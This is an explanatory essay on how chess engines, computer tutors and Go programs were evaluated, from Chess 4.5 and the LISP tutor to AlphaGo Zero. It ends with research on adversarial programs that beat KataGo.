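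David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had written one of the strongest selective programs of the early 1970s. In 1973 they gave up selective search and wrote Chess 4.0, which examined every legal move to a set depth. Chessprogramming wiki's *Peter W. Frey* credits Frey with suggesting the change. He was a colleague at Northwestern who argued for brute force when most AI researchers were losing interest in it.

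The benefit was not obvious at first. Chess 4.0 won the 1973 North American computer championship, but its selective predecessors had won that event too. In 1974 it finished second to the Soviet program Kaissa at the first world computer championship. The clearest improvement came in 1976, when Slate and Atkin ran Chess 4.5 on a faster computer, using what Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, notes was the same version of the program as the year before. The program entered the B section of a California tournament and won all five games against people rated between 1693 and 1784. Slate and Atkin had thought it belonged a class lower, and one opponent called it the strongest "1572 player" he had ever seen.

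By the Elo formula, a player whose true rating was 1572 would have an expected score of about 0.33 against the weakest of the five opponents, who was rated 1693. The chance of such a player beating all five is at most 0.33⁵, or about 1 in 250. The result showed that Slate and Atkin had underrated their program.

In February 1977 Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open. That September its successor, Chess 4.6, beat the grandmaster Michael Stean in a speed game, during which Stean called it a genius. According to Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977), the chess establishment had held computers in contempt until Northwestern's program began to win human tournaments.

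The program still had serious weaknesses. David Levy, an International Master, had bet several AI researchers, including McCarthy, that no program would beat him in a match by September 1978. In April 1977 Levy beat Chess 4.5 by exploiting what Frey describes as its inability to make long-range plans, and he went on to win the bet. A master watching these games could reasonably have said that the program did not understand chess. But computers were getting faster every year, and a faster computer could make up for some of this lack of understanding by searching deeper.

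In December 1978 Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with purpose-built circuits, beat Chess 4.7. Belle examined about 5,000 positions a second and Chess 4.7 about 3,600. Two years later Belle tied for first place in the world computer championship with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considers this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for less chess knowledge. But the two programs ran on very different hardware, so one playoff cannot isolate the effect of the search method. The history of Blitz also supports Marsland's view. Its programmers had used selective search and found that the time saved was often not worth the risk of discarding a good move. They switched to full search on a Cray supercomputer, and the renamed Cray Blitz won the 1983 world championship.

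### Deep Blue

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University put much of Belle's approach on a single chip and built Deep Thought, which reached grandmaster strength by the end of the 1980s. In 1989 an interviewer asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would ever hold the title. He replied, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" (translated from the French in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*).

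IBM hired members of the team, and their next machine, Deep Blue, lost a match to Kasparov in 1996. An improved version won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, some 55,000 times as many as Chess 4.7. With well-ordered pruning, each further half-move multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9, so the extra speed adds roughly six half-moves of depth.

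Deep Blue departed from a pure type A design by following forcing lines further than others and discarding some moves deep in the search. Grandmasters helped the team prepare the program's openings and tune its evaluation of positions. People still supplied much of its chess knowledge, but it did not choose its moves by reasoning as they did.

The match was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 Elo points, and Kasparov would have won the match if he had won one of the two games he lost. Later programs were clearly stronger than any human player. By 2017, one of the main computer chess championships rated the program Stockfish at 3226, well above the highest human rating.

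### McCarthy's complaint

Computer scientists had by then stopped asking whether a program thought like a master. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes a field that began as a way to gain insight into the human mind and came to measure success by victory over the best players. Prize money encouraged the change because it rewarded only playing strength. The Fredkin Prize, which Marsland describes, offered $5,000 for a program with a US master rating, $10,000 for a rating of 2500 and $100,000 for beating the world champion. The builders of Belle, Deep Thought and Deep Blue won the three awards in that order.

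McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, objected to this in 1997. Researchers had long called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple case on which to study general questions. McCarthy said that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies. He cited Barbara Liskov's research on endgames as an example of what chess could teach. Chess books teach readers to tell whether one endgame position is an improvement on another, but don't give a full procedure for winning. McCarthy thought this kind of comparison was an important part of human intelligence.

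The argument for judging programs by strength is that it was the only test everyone accepted. Researchers disagreed about how masters think, so they would also have disagreed about whether a program thought like one, but nobody could dispute who won a game. Marsland notes that chess, unlike some other problems, has well-established standards for measuring performance. Competition also exposed bad ideas. Marsland observes that almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts failed at chess, while simple methods, hard work and public testing succeeded.

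This reply justifies holding contests, but not the rules they used. McCarthy himself suggested a tournament in which every program would run on the same model of computer with one second per move. The program with the most points would still win, but nobody could win by buying a faster machine. This would reward better ideas about search, though not necessarily ideas closer to how humans think.

### Engines grade the masters

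Strong chess programs, usually called engines, now grade human play. The engine estimates the value of the position after the best move it can find, and again after the move the player chose. The difference is what the move lost, measured in pawns:

loss = value after the engine's best move − value after the move played

If White stands at +0.60 after the best move and +0.25 after the move played, the move lost 0.35 of a pawn. If the same player's next three moves lose 0.05, 0 and 0, the average loss is (0.35 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.10, and the player has matched the engine on two moves out of four. A second player who matches the engine on three moves out of four but loses 0.80 on the other agrees with the engine more often but plays worse, with an average loss of 0.20.

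Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found this pattern in real games. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), he used the engine Komodo to grade ten published games between Stockfish and AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. Komodo's preferred move matched Stockfish's 68.5% of the time and AlphaZero's 59.5% of the time. Yet AlphaZero's average error was smaller, at 0.019 per move compared with 0.027 for Stockfish. Regan did not draw conclusions about the two programs from so few games, all of which were AlphaZero wins selected by its developers. When a version of Stockfish did the grading, the average errors were almost equal.

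An engine's estimate is also a proxy for the result with perfect play, which, as Shannon pointed out, is always a win, a draw or a loss. A move that reduces an advantage from nine pawns to six may not change that result. Regan's method leaves out positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

Actual results support the use of these grades. Regan found that average error rises almost exactly in step with falling Elo ratings, which are based on the games players win and lose. However, the method needs many games. An estimate of one player's strength from nine or ten games typically has a margin of error of 200 rating points or more. Regan also uses engine comparisons to look for cheating, since a person whose moves match an engine's much more often than their rating predicts may be using one.

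## Computer tutors stop emulating human tutors, 1970–2011

The natural test of a computer tutor is how much its students learn, since it has no opponent to beat. For many years the researchers who built computer tutors rarely measured this, because they were trying to make a computer behave like a private tutor.

### SCHOLAR and the two-sigma claim

Teaching programs of the 1960s mostly ran drills. A teacher wrote every question, expected answer and reply in advance. In *CAI Problems and Prospects*, Feurzeig and Papert (1969) noted that such a program had to be useful but did not need to be intelligent, and asked whether a computer could become "an intelligent artificial teacher".

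Jaime Carbonell's SCHOLAR, described in 1970, was the first serious attempt to emulate a human tutor. It discussed the geography of South America with a student in typed English. Carbonell stored facts as a network of linked concepts instead of writing questions in advance. A program of this kind can use a link between Chile and its capital to compose a question, check the student's answer, or answer a question from the student.

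Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson write in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (1997) that conversation proved so hard, and so interesting, that research on understanding language took priority over research on teaching with dialogue. Balacheff (2012) suggests this was close to Carbonell's own aim, which was to model a conversation with a knowledgeable person who corrects errors without necessarily working out where they came from.

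Researchers usually judged a tutor by how much student behaviour it could interpret and respond to. Corbett and colleagues reviewed the non-invited papers at two international conferences on computer tutors, in 1992 and 1996, and found that only a quarter included any empirical evaluation. About one in forty compared how much students learned with the tutor and with another way of teaching.

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom gave designers a reason based on learning to imitate human tutors. Drawing on two of his students' dissertations, he reported that tutored students scored two standard deviations above conventionally taught ones, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Bloom called the search for an equally effective but cheaper method the "two-sigma problem", after the symbol for standard deviation. If human tutors had that large an effect,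 a program that reproduced even half of it would be very valuable.

### Model tracing on a LISP exercise

In 1983, John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building computer tutors for geometry proofs and the programming language LISP. In *Cognitive Tutors* (1995), Anderson, Corbett and colleagues recall starting with an "ill-defined goal" of interacting with students as a private tutor would. They built the tutors mainly to test Anderson's theory of learning, which treats a skill as a large collection of if–then rules. The tutors used these rules to represent how a competent student would work through a problem, whereas MYCIN used similar rules to represent what a specialist would conclude about a patient.

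The tutor runs these rules alongside the student, a method called model tracing. At each point the rules generate every acceptable next step, and the tutor compares the student's entry with them. If the entry matches, the tutor displays no message. If it matches a rule the designers wrote to represent a common mistake, the tutor displays the explanation attached to that rule. The tutor shows the next correct step to a student who asks for help or keeps making errors.

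In one exercise, the student has to write a function called create-list that takes a positive whole number and returns all the numbers from 1 up to it. Given 8, it should return (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8). The instructions tell the student to count down, so that each new number can go at the front of the list. Anderson and colleagues give a made-up session, which includes these exchanges:

1. The student starts to write a loop. The function needs variables first, so the tutor displays a reminder to create them.
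2. The student begins to create a variable. The function needs two, a counter and the growing list, and the tutor cannot tell which one the student has in mind. It displays a menu and asks.
3. The student sets the counter to 1, which would be right for counting up. The tutor points out that the starting value should change each time someone uses the function, and asks where that value comes from.
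4. The student has to put 7 in front of the list (8) and uses the command "list". The tutor explains that this would give (7 (8)), a list inside a list, and the student switches to "cons", which gives (7 8).

The menu in the second exchange is awkward, and few human tutors would need one. It means the program does not have to guess the student's intentions, which becomes very hard when many different plans could explain the same few symbols. The program's messages explain only why the entry is wrong, and it does not infer why the student holds a mistaken idea.

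Model tracing scores students by agreement with a model, so it can reject a correct solution that the model's rules do not generate. In some later versions of the LISP tutor, students could finish a program before the tutor commented on it. When the tutor did not recognise a finished program, it ran the program on test cases and accepted it if it passed. Only about 5% of the unrecognised programs passed, so for these short, tightly specified exercises, disagreement with the model was nearly always a real mistake.

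### Knowledge tracing

The LISP tutor also estimated which rules each student had learned. Answers are only partial evidence of this, because a student may guess correctly without knowing a rule or slip despite knowing it. The tutor's method, knowledge tracing, accounts for both possibilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose the tutor puts the probability that a student knows a rule at 0.40. A student who knows it slips 10% of the time, and a student who doesn't know it guesses right 20% of the time. If the student answers correctly, the new probability is

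(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The student may also have learned the rule from this attempt. If the chance of learning it at each attempt is 0.15, the tutor adds that share of the remaining doubt:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79

A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.95. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.22, even after adding the chance of learning.

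The tutor sets more problems until the estimate for every rule in the section is close to certainty, and only then lets the student move on. Teachers call this mastery learning, though they usually apply it to a whole unit rather than to single rules. Anderson and colleagues report that the estimates accurately predicted which exercises students would get right on a later test. They could therefore check the estimates against students' performance, without asking whether a human tutor would have made the same ones.

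### What the experiments changed

Because the tutor was a program, the Carnegie Mellon group could change one feature without changing the others. Several of the features that made it resemble a person had little effect on learning.

Designers had written the algebra tutor's messages in long, natural English, partly to make it seem intelligent. When a member of the group compared these with terse messages, students did slightly better with the terse ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students knew they were using a computer, wanted to solve the problem, and were often impatient with long messages.

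Explanations had a clearer but temporary effect. Some students of the LISP tutor received an explanation of each error, while others learned only that they had made one. Students who received explanations made errors on 15% of steps, compared with 22% for the others, and corrected 65% of their errors at the first try, compared with 38%. But the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on a quiz straight afterwards (90% with explanations, 91% without) or on the final exam (76% with, 80% without).

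The first study of explanations in the geometry tutor gave the same result. Jean McKendree, who ran the study, then rewrote the messages to fit the specific problems more closely, and this time students also did better on the final test. Anderson and colleagues attribute the different results to the amount of practice. They argue that explanations saved the LISP students time because they had enough exercises to reach a high level with or without them, while better explanations raised the geometry students' scores because their time was short and roughly constant.

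Another experiment tested when the tutor should step in. Four groups worked through the same five LISP lessons with different versions of the tutor, then took one test on paper and one on a computer.

| Version | What happened after an error | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | The tutor explained the error and required a correction at once | 55% |
| Error flagging | The tutor marked the error in bold and explained it on request | 55% |
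| Feedback on demand | The tutor gave no sign of the error until the student asked | 58% |
| No feedback | The student could ask only whether the solution was correct | 43% |

The three groups with feedback did not differ significantly in their scores, and all three outscored the group without it. Anderson and colleagues think the group without feedback scored lower because its students left a quarter of the exercises unsolved. On this view, students learn from the problems they solve and understand, and a tutor helps mainly by getting them to a solution. Students with immediate feedback also finished in about a third of the time that students without feedback took.

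By 1995 the group had "totally abandoned" its "original conception of tutoring as human emulation." They now thought of a tutor as a learning environment that supplies useful problems and helpful information. They also suggested that tutors seem to work better when they are presented as nonhuman tools. The evidence for that stronger claim is thin, since the comparison of terse and humanlike messages found no significant difference. The experiments do support the weaker claim that imitating a human tutor's conversation was not necessary for the gains they measured.

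The group stopped imitating the teacher but kept its model of how a student solves problems, and still considered that model essential.

### A null result, and the case for measuring time

The geometry tutor raised scores on an 80-point test by 14 points, more than one standard deviation, when each student had a computer. When two students shared a computer, the gain was 4 points and not statistically significant. The algebra tutor, tested in the 1987–1988 school year, made no difference.

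Anderson and colleagues mainly blame the algebra tutor's interface. Students worked in a diagram of boxes, but on the test they had to rewrite equations line by line on paper, and it was not obvious how the two corresponded. The geometry tutor also used an unusual diagram, but the teacher had shown students how it corresponded to an ordinary written proof. The algebra students may have become good at using the tutor without getting better at the algebra on the test. Scoring them only on the tutor's own exercises would not have revealed this.

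The teacher also made a difference in a trial of a later geometry tutor. Students who had both the tutor and a teacher closely involved in the project averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight. Students with only the tutor, only that teacher, or neither averaged just over three. The higher average therefore depended on having both.

The group also disliked how education researchers reported such gains. A gain of 14 points on an 80-point test was hard to interpret, and an effect size depends partly on the spread of scores. The group called effect sizes "virtually meaningless except to establish the direction of the difference". They proposed setting a standard and measuring how long students take to reach it. If one class needs 30 hours and a tutored class needs 10, tutoring saves 20 hours, however much the students vary.

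By this measure the LISP tutor did very well, since its students reached at least the same standard in about a third of the time. But the measure has practical problems. Schools must let each student continue until they reach the standard, and the group itself had to compare scores after a fixed time in its algebra and geometry classes. Some students may also never reach the standard, as the unsolved LISP exercises suggest. Researchers mostly kept reporting effect sizes, so later reviewers had to use them.

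### VanLehn's review and Bloom's figure

In 2011 Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reviewed experiments that compared human tutors, computer tutors and teaching without a tutor. He sorted computer tutors by how closely they follow a student's reasoning:

- Answer-based tutors respond only to the student's final answer.
- Step-based tutors respond to each step, such as an equation or a line of code. The LISP tutor is one of these.
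- Substep-based tutors also discuss the reasoning behind a step, usually in typed conversation.

Many researchers expected tutoring to work better when it gave feedback on smaller pieces of a student's reasoning, with human tutors best of all. VanLehn (2011) gives their argument in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*. A student who learns only that the final answer is wrong must search a long chain of reasoning for the mistake. The chain is shorter if the tutor responds to every step, and shorter still if a human tutor can interrupt at any moment. Common estimates put the effect sizes at 0.3 for answer-based tutors, 1.0 for the more advanced programs and 2.0 for human tutors.

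The review found something different. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, gives these averages against students who studied the same content without tutoring:

| Type of tutoring | Average effect size | Number of comparisons | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 | 40% |
| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 | 68% |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 | 54% |
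| Human | 0.79 | 10 | 80% |

The figures in the table come from different experiments with different students and tests, so subtracting one from another can mislead. Substep-based tutors have a low figure, but in 11 direct comparisons with step-based tutors they did better by an average of 0.16, though no single difference was reliable. These comparisons don't support the idea that humanlike conversation does harm. Human and step-based tutors differ by 0.03 in the table, but in ten direct comparisons human tutors did better by an average of 0.21, and three of the differences were reliable.

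VanLehn concluded that the benefit of finer-grained interaction levels off once a tutor responds to each step. Human tutors may still be slightly better, but by much less than researchers had believed.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that gave every student the same content. *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) describes seven such experiments in physics. Students answered "why" questions, and when an answer missed a point or got one wrong, they received help from a human tutor, one of two conversational programs, or a short written explanation. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* reports that in the first two experiments these four groups learned about equally, and all beat students who only read a textbook by roughly one standard deviation. Conversation had a large advantage only when beginners studied material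 written for more advanced students. A person or program that can ask questions is probably most useful when the written explanation is too hard for the reader.

Bloom's two standard deviations also overstated the effect of human tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, point out that the tutored students in both dissertations also had mastery learning. A second group had mastery learning without tutors and scored 1.2 standard deviations above the ordinary class. Tutors added only 0.8, close to VanLehn's average for human tutoring. Even that comparison favoured the tutors, because tutored students had to score 90% before moving on and the second group only 80%. Mastery learning therefore accounted for more than half of the effect that had inspired designers to copy human tutors, and the LISP tutor's knowledge tracing could provide it without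 resembling a person.

The figures for computer tutors also need caution. Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66 in 50 controlled evaluations, but it was 0.73 on tests the researchers wrote themselves and only 0.13 on standardised tests, which cover much that the tutor did not teach. Two reviews of Cognitive Tutor, the school mathematics program that grew out of the Carnegie Mellon work, found average effects close to zero in six high-school algebra evaluations and 0.12 in seven school mathematics evaluations.

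### The tutors that designers had imagined

Researchers had also been copying a kind of tutor who hardly existed, one who diagnoses a student's misconceptions, chooses each problem to suit the student, and asks questions that lead the student to see the flaw in a wrong answer. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reviews studies of real sessions and finds that tutors seldom do any of this. They usually know which correct ideas a student has yet to learn, but rarely know which false ideas the student holds. Tutors also did not become more effective when researchers gave them a detailed diagnosis of those false ideas.

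Most human tutors work through a standard sequence of problems from easy to hard, and move on after two or three correct answers in a row. The program's rule for moving on is similar, since two correct answers took the estimate to 0.95 in the knowledge tracing example above. Students also ask few questions, even though they are free to. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students asked about 3.3 substantial questions an hour.

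These findings help explain how simple programs could match human tutors. But they describe what tutors commonly do, and VanLehn accepts that tutors sometimes use more sophisticated methods. A program that copied the best tutors might still beat one that did not.

### AutoTutor and Guru

Some researchers kept pursuing that possibility. AutoTutor, from the University of Memphis, holds a typed conversation with the student through an animated character. It asks a question that needs an explanation, compares the student's answer with a list of expected points, and offers a hint when a point is missing. If hints and more specific prompts fail, it states the point.

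Guru, a later program in the same style, teaches high-school biology. Its designers analysed about 50 hours of sessions with ten expert tutors, who had at least five years' experience, a teaching licence and a good local reputation. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues argue in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (2025) that expert tutors interact more, diagnose more and give more discriminating feedback than novices. If those habits help students learn, copying them should help too.

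In a nine-week trial in 2011, 34 students at one American school each alternated between the computer tutor Guru and a human tutor, on topics their biology teacher had covered the week before. Untutored topics from the same lessons served as a comparison.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct straight after | Correct on the delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Human tutor | 43% | 63% | 56% |
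| Class only | 44% | 49% | 40% |

Guru and the human tutors both did better than class teaching alone, with effect sizes of 0.50 and 0.44 straight after the session and 0.45 and 0.47 on the delayed test. The difference between the two was not significant. Guru imitated expert tutors, but the trial did not compare it with any. The four human tutors were biology students or recent graduates with one day's training in tutoring. They also taught groups of two to four, whereas each student used Guru alone.

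The trial therefore shows that Guru worked about as well as people who knew biology but had little tutoring experience. It cannot show that modelling experts made Guru better, because it did not include a version modelled on novices. Olney and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results fit the view that tutoring expertise adds little beyond knowledge of the subject. They also argue that such trials may handicap expert tutors, who decide what to teach as they go, because researchers fix the content in advance to compare conditions fairly. That objection is reasonable, but the extra value of expert tutoring remains unproven until a trial overcomes it.

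### Methods that human tutors do not use

VanLehn thought computer tutors could surpass people by doing things people don't do. One of his examples, a physics program called Cordillera, repeatedly had to decide whether to ask the student for the next step or provide it. Researchers first let it choose at random with 64 students. They then used reinforcement learning, with the students' learning gains as the reward, to find a better rule. A later group of 29 students, taught using the new rule, outperformed the first group by 0.84 standard deviations. The method didn't require imitating a human tutor, though random choice is an easy baseline to beat.

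Another program, Pyrenees, taught a strict procedure for solving problems. The student starts from the unknown quantity, picks a principle that contains it, writes the equation, and repeats these steps for any new unknown in that equation. Neither experts nor novices normally work this way, and the physics instructors the researchers approached refused to teach it. Yet students who learned probability with Pyrenees scored 1.17 standard deviations higher than students who used Andes, an ordinary step-based tutor. Both groups then studied physics with Andes, and the Pyrenees group scored 1.28 standard deviations higher, although nobody had taught those students to use the procedure for physics.

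The experiment included no human tutors, so it does not show that Pyrenees beats them. VanLehn's suggestion that computer tutors may now be better than human tutors relies on separate studies in which human and step-based tutors did about equally well.

### The lost ambition

Schools mostly adopted much simpler programs. Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, contrasts them with the early vision of a tutor that would be as perceptive as a teacher, hold real conversations, respond to a student's motivation and improve its own teaching. Research projects had built most of these features in some form, but the programs used by tens or hundreds of thousands of students had almost none of them. ASSISTments, one of the most popular, sets mathematics problems, offers prewritten hints, and moves a student on after three correct answers in a row.

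Baker had spent much of his career working on the richer kind of tutor and still hoped to see it in ordinary classrooms, but he also proposed that simple programs might be a better approach. The designers of ASSISTments had improved it by running hundreds of quick randomised trials to test, for example, whether hints work better as text or video. Teachers read its reports on the previous night's homework and adjust their lessons accordingly. In this view, the program can stay simple because people supply the intelligence when they design it and when they act on what it records.

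A drawback of such programs is what they leave out. One reviewer of the 1995 article suspected that the Carnegie Mellon group had chosen subjects that suited its if–then rules and neglected the rest. Anderson and colleagues largely agreed. They had considered building a tutor for cognitive psychology but dropped the idea because undergraduate courses in it consisted mostly of facts. Tests can also show that students reached a goal sooner without showing whether the goal was worth choosing. Anderson and colleagues said that ten years of experiments gave them no basis for deciding what schools should teach, such as how to balance job skills against preparation for college mathematics.

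## Go programs that learn without human games, and what win rates miss

The rules of a board game determine who won, so a program can learn from wins and losses alone if it plays enough games. The easiest opponent to provide is a copy of the program itself. Researchers call this form of reinforcement learning self-play.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM tried both imitation and self-play in backgammon. For Neurogammon, in 1989, Tesauro trained a neural network to choose the moves that an expert had chosen in recorded positions. TD-Gammon, which followed in the early 1990s, learned from games against itself. Its network estimated the chance of winning from each position. Training moved each estimate towards the one made a move later, or towards the actual result at the end of the game. If an estimate of 0.60 fell to 0.50 a move later, a program that corrects a tenth of the difference would change the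 first estimate to

0.60 + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.59

TD-Gammon became much stronger than Neurogammon and reached master level, but it still needed some human knowledge. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues note in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that TD-Gammon and other early self-play programs used hand-designed descriptions of the position. Backgammon also suits self-play because its dice, which Go lacks, lead a program into a wide variety of positions even when it plays both sides.

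### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) puts the number of possible seven-move openings at 94 quadrillion. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played only at a strong amateur level.

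DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained AlphaGo in two stages. It first trained a neural network, the "policy network", to predict the moves of human experts, which is imitation learning. It then improved this network through self-play, and used more self-play games to train a "value network" to predict the winner from a given position. During a game, the policy network picked out promising moves for a search to examine, and the value network helped evaluate the resulting positions. This selective search resembles Shannon's type B design for chess, except that AlphaGo learned from examples which moves to consider.

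AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Under the imitation formula, such a move carries a penalty of −ln 0.0001, or about 9.2, compared with 0.11 for a move with a probability of 0.9. Imitation alone would almost never have produced the move. AlphaGo played it because its search rated the move above the alternatives.

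### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the first stage and learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher. It has a single network, which takes a position and gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

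1. Search: before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate for the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that have a high p but few visits so far, where c is a constant: U = c × p × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move).
2. Play: each move's share of the visits, π, is usually a better guide than p, because the search has looked ahead. The program chooses its moves from π until the game ends.
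3. Training: the program adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to the actual result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that discourages overfitting, it minimises (z − v)² − Σ π ln p.
4. Replacement: the new network plays 400 games against the best earlier one, and takes its place only if it wins more than 55% of them. A network of equal strength would manage this about one time in fifty.

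Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The values of π are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, so the second move ranks highest after the search. The part of the formula with π and p equals 1.09, and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if p changed to match π. If v is 0.2 and the program loses the game, the other part is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, so training also lowers v.

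AlphaGo Zero still learns by copying, but it copies its own search instead of a person. If π were 1 for a human expert's move and 0 for every other move, the second part of the formula would become −ln p, which is exactly the penalty in behavioural cloning. Unlike a collection of human games, the search improves as the network does. The program can also check its estimates against the result z, which comes from the rules of Go.

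Go has no dice to vary the games, so DeepMind added random noise to the search and had the program choose the first 30 moves of each game partly by chance. The program was also given the rules of Go and used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. It played 4.9 million games in three days. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it didn't learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early, until much later in training.

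### Two networks of the same design

AlphaGo Zero became famous for its match results, but a less well-known experiment better compares imitation with self-play. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online server. It then tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games, measuring how often each network's most probable move matched the one played.

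| Training | Size and time | Match with professionals' moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% |
| Self-play | 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play | 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, and at first it also played better. But the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of starting training, so an evaluator who judged the two by how well they predicted professionals' moves would have picked the weaker player.

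The larger self-play network, which trained for longer, played better than the smaller one and also matched professionals' moves slightly more often, so expert agreement did not always fall as strength rose. Agreement is some evidence of strength because good moves are often the ones professionals choose, but ranking these networks by agreement gives the wrong order.

Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games, but their table lists a larger error for it, 0.207 compared with 0.177 for the self-play network of the same size. A network that always gave both players an equal chance of winning would have an error of 0.25.

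Many positions in Go have several good moves, so a professional whose move doesn't match a program's has not necessarily made a mistake. In the table, even a network trained solely to predict human moves missed nearly half of the professionals' choices. This suggests that Gavin was wrong to conclude, in a blog post, from the match of about 50% that the best human players choose an inferior move at least half the time and that experts in more complex fields probably do no better. In the comments, Gavin also conceded that the argument wrongly treats the moves of a game as independent.

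### The 100–0 match and the Elo ratings

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It used four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. The score doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, because DeepMind had also changed the network design. In separate tests, a newer type of network raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 Elo points, and combining its two networks into one added about 600 more.

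AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm, but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs. Master won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals, and in 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11.

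| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The ratings predicted the match against Master well. A lead of 327 points gives an expected score of 0.87, and AlphaGo Zero scored 0.89.

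The ratings are a weaker guide to how AlphaGo Zero would do against other opponents, because they come almost entirely from games between programs. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to connect the scale to human players, since the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. AlphaGo Zero's own rating is connected to human players indirectly, through its wins over programs that had beaten people.

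This reasoning assumes that a player who beats the winner would also beat the loser. Suppose program A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If they play each other equally often, all three will have the same rating, and the Elo formula will predict a score of 0.50 in every game, although the real score is always 1 or 0. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rarer among strong players in games like Go.

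### A weak program that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found such a cycle. The team attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

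The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing at such moments, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. This one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works on the original KataGo:

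| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. At 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

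The adversary beats KataGo in 97.3% of games but loses to amateurs. Its games against KataGo alone would put its rating about 620 Elo points above KataGo's, while its games against amateurs alone would put it below theirs, so no single rating can predict both results.

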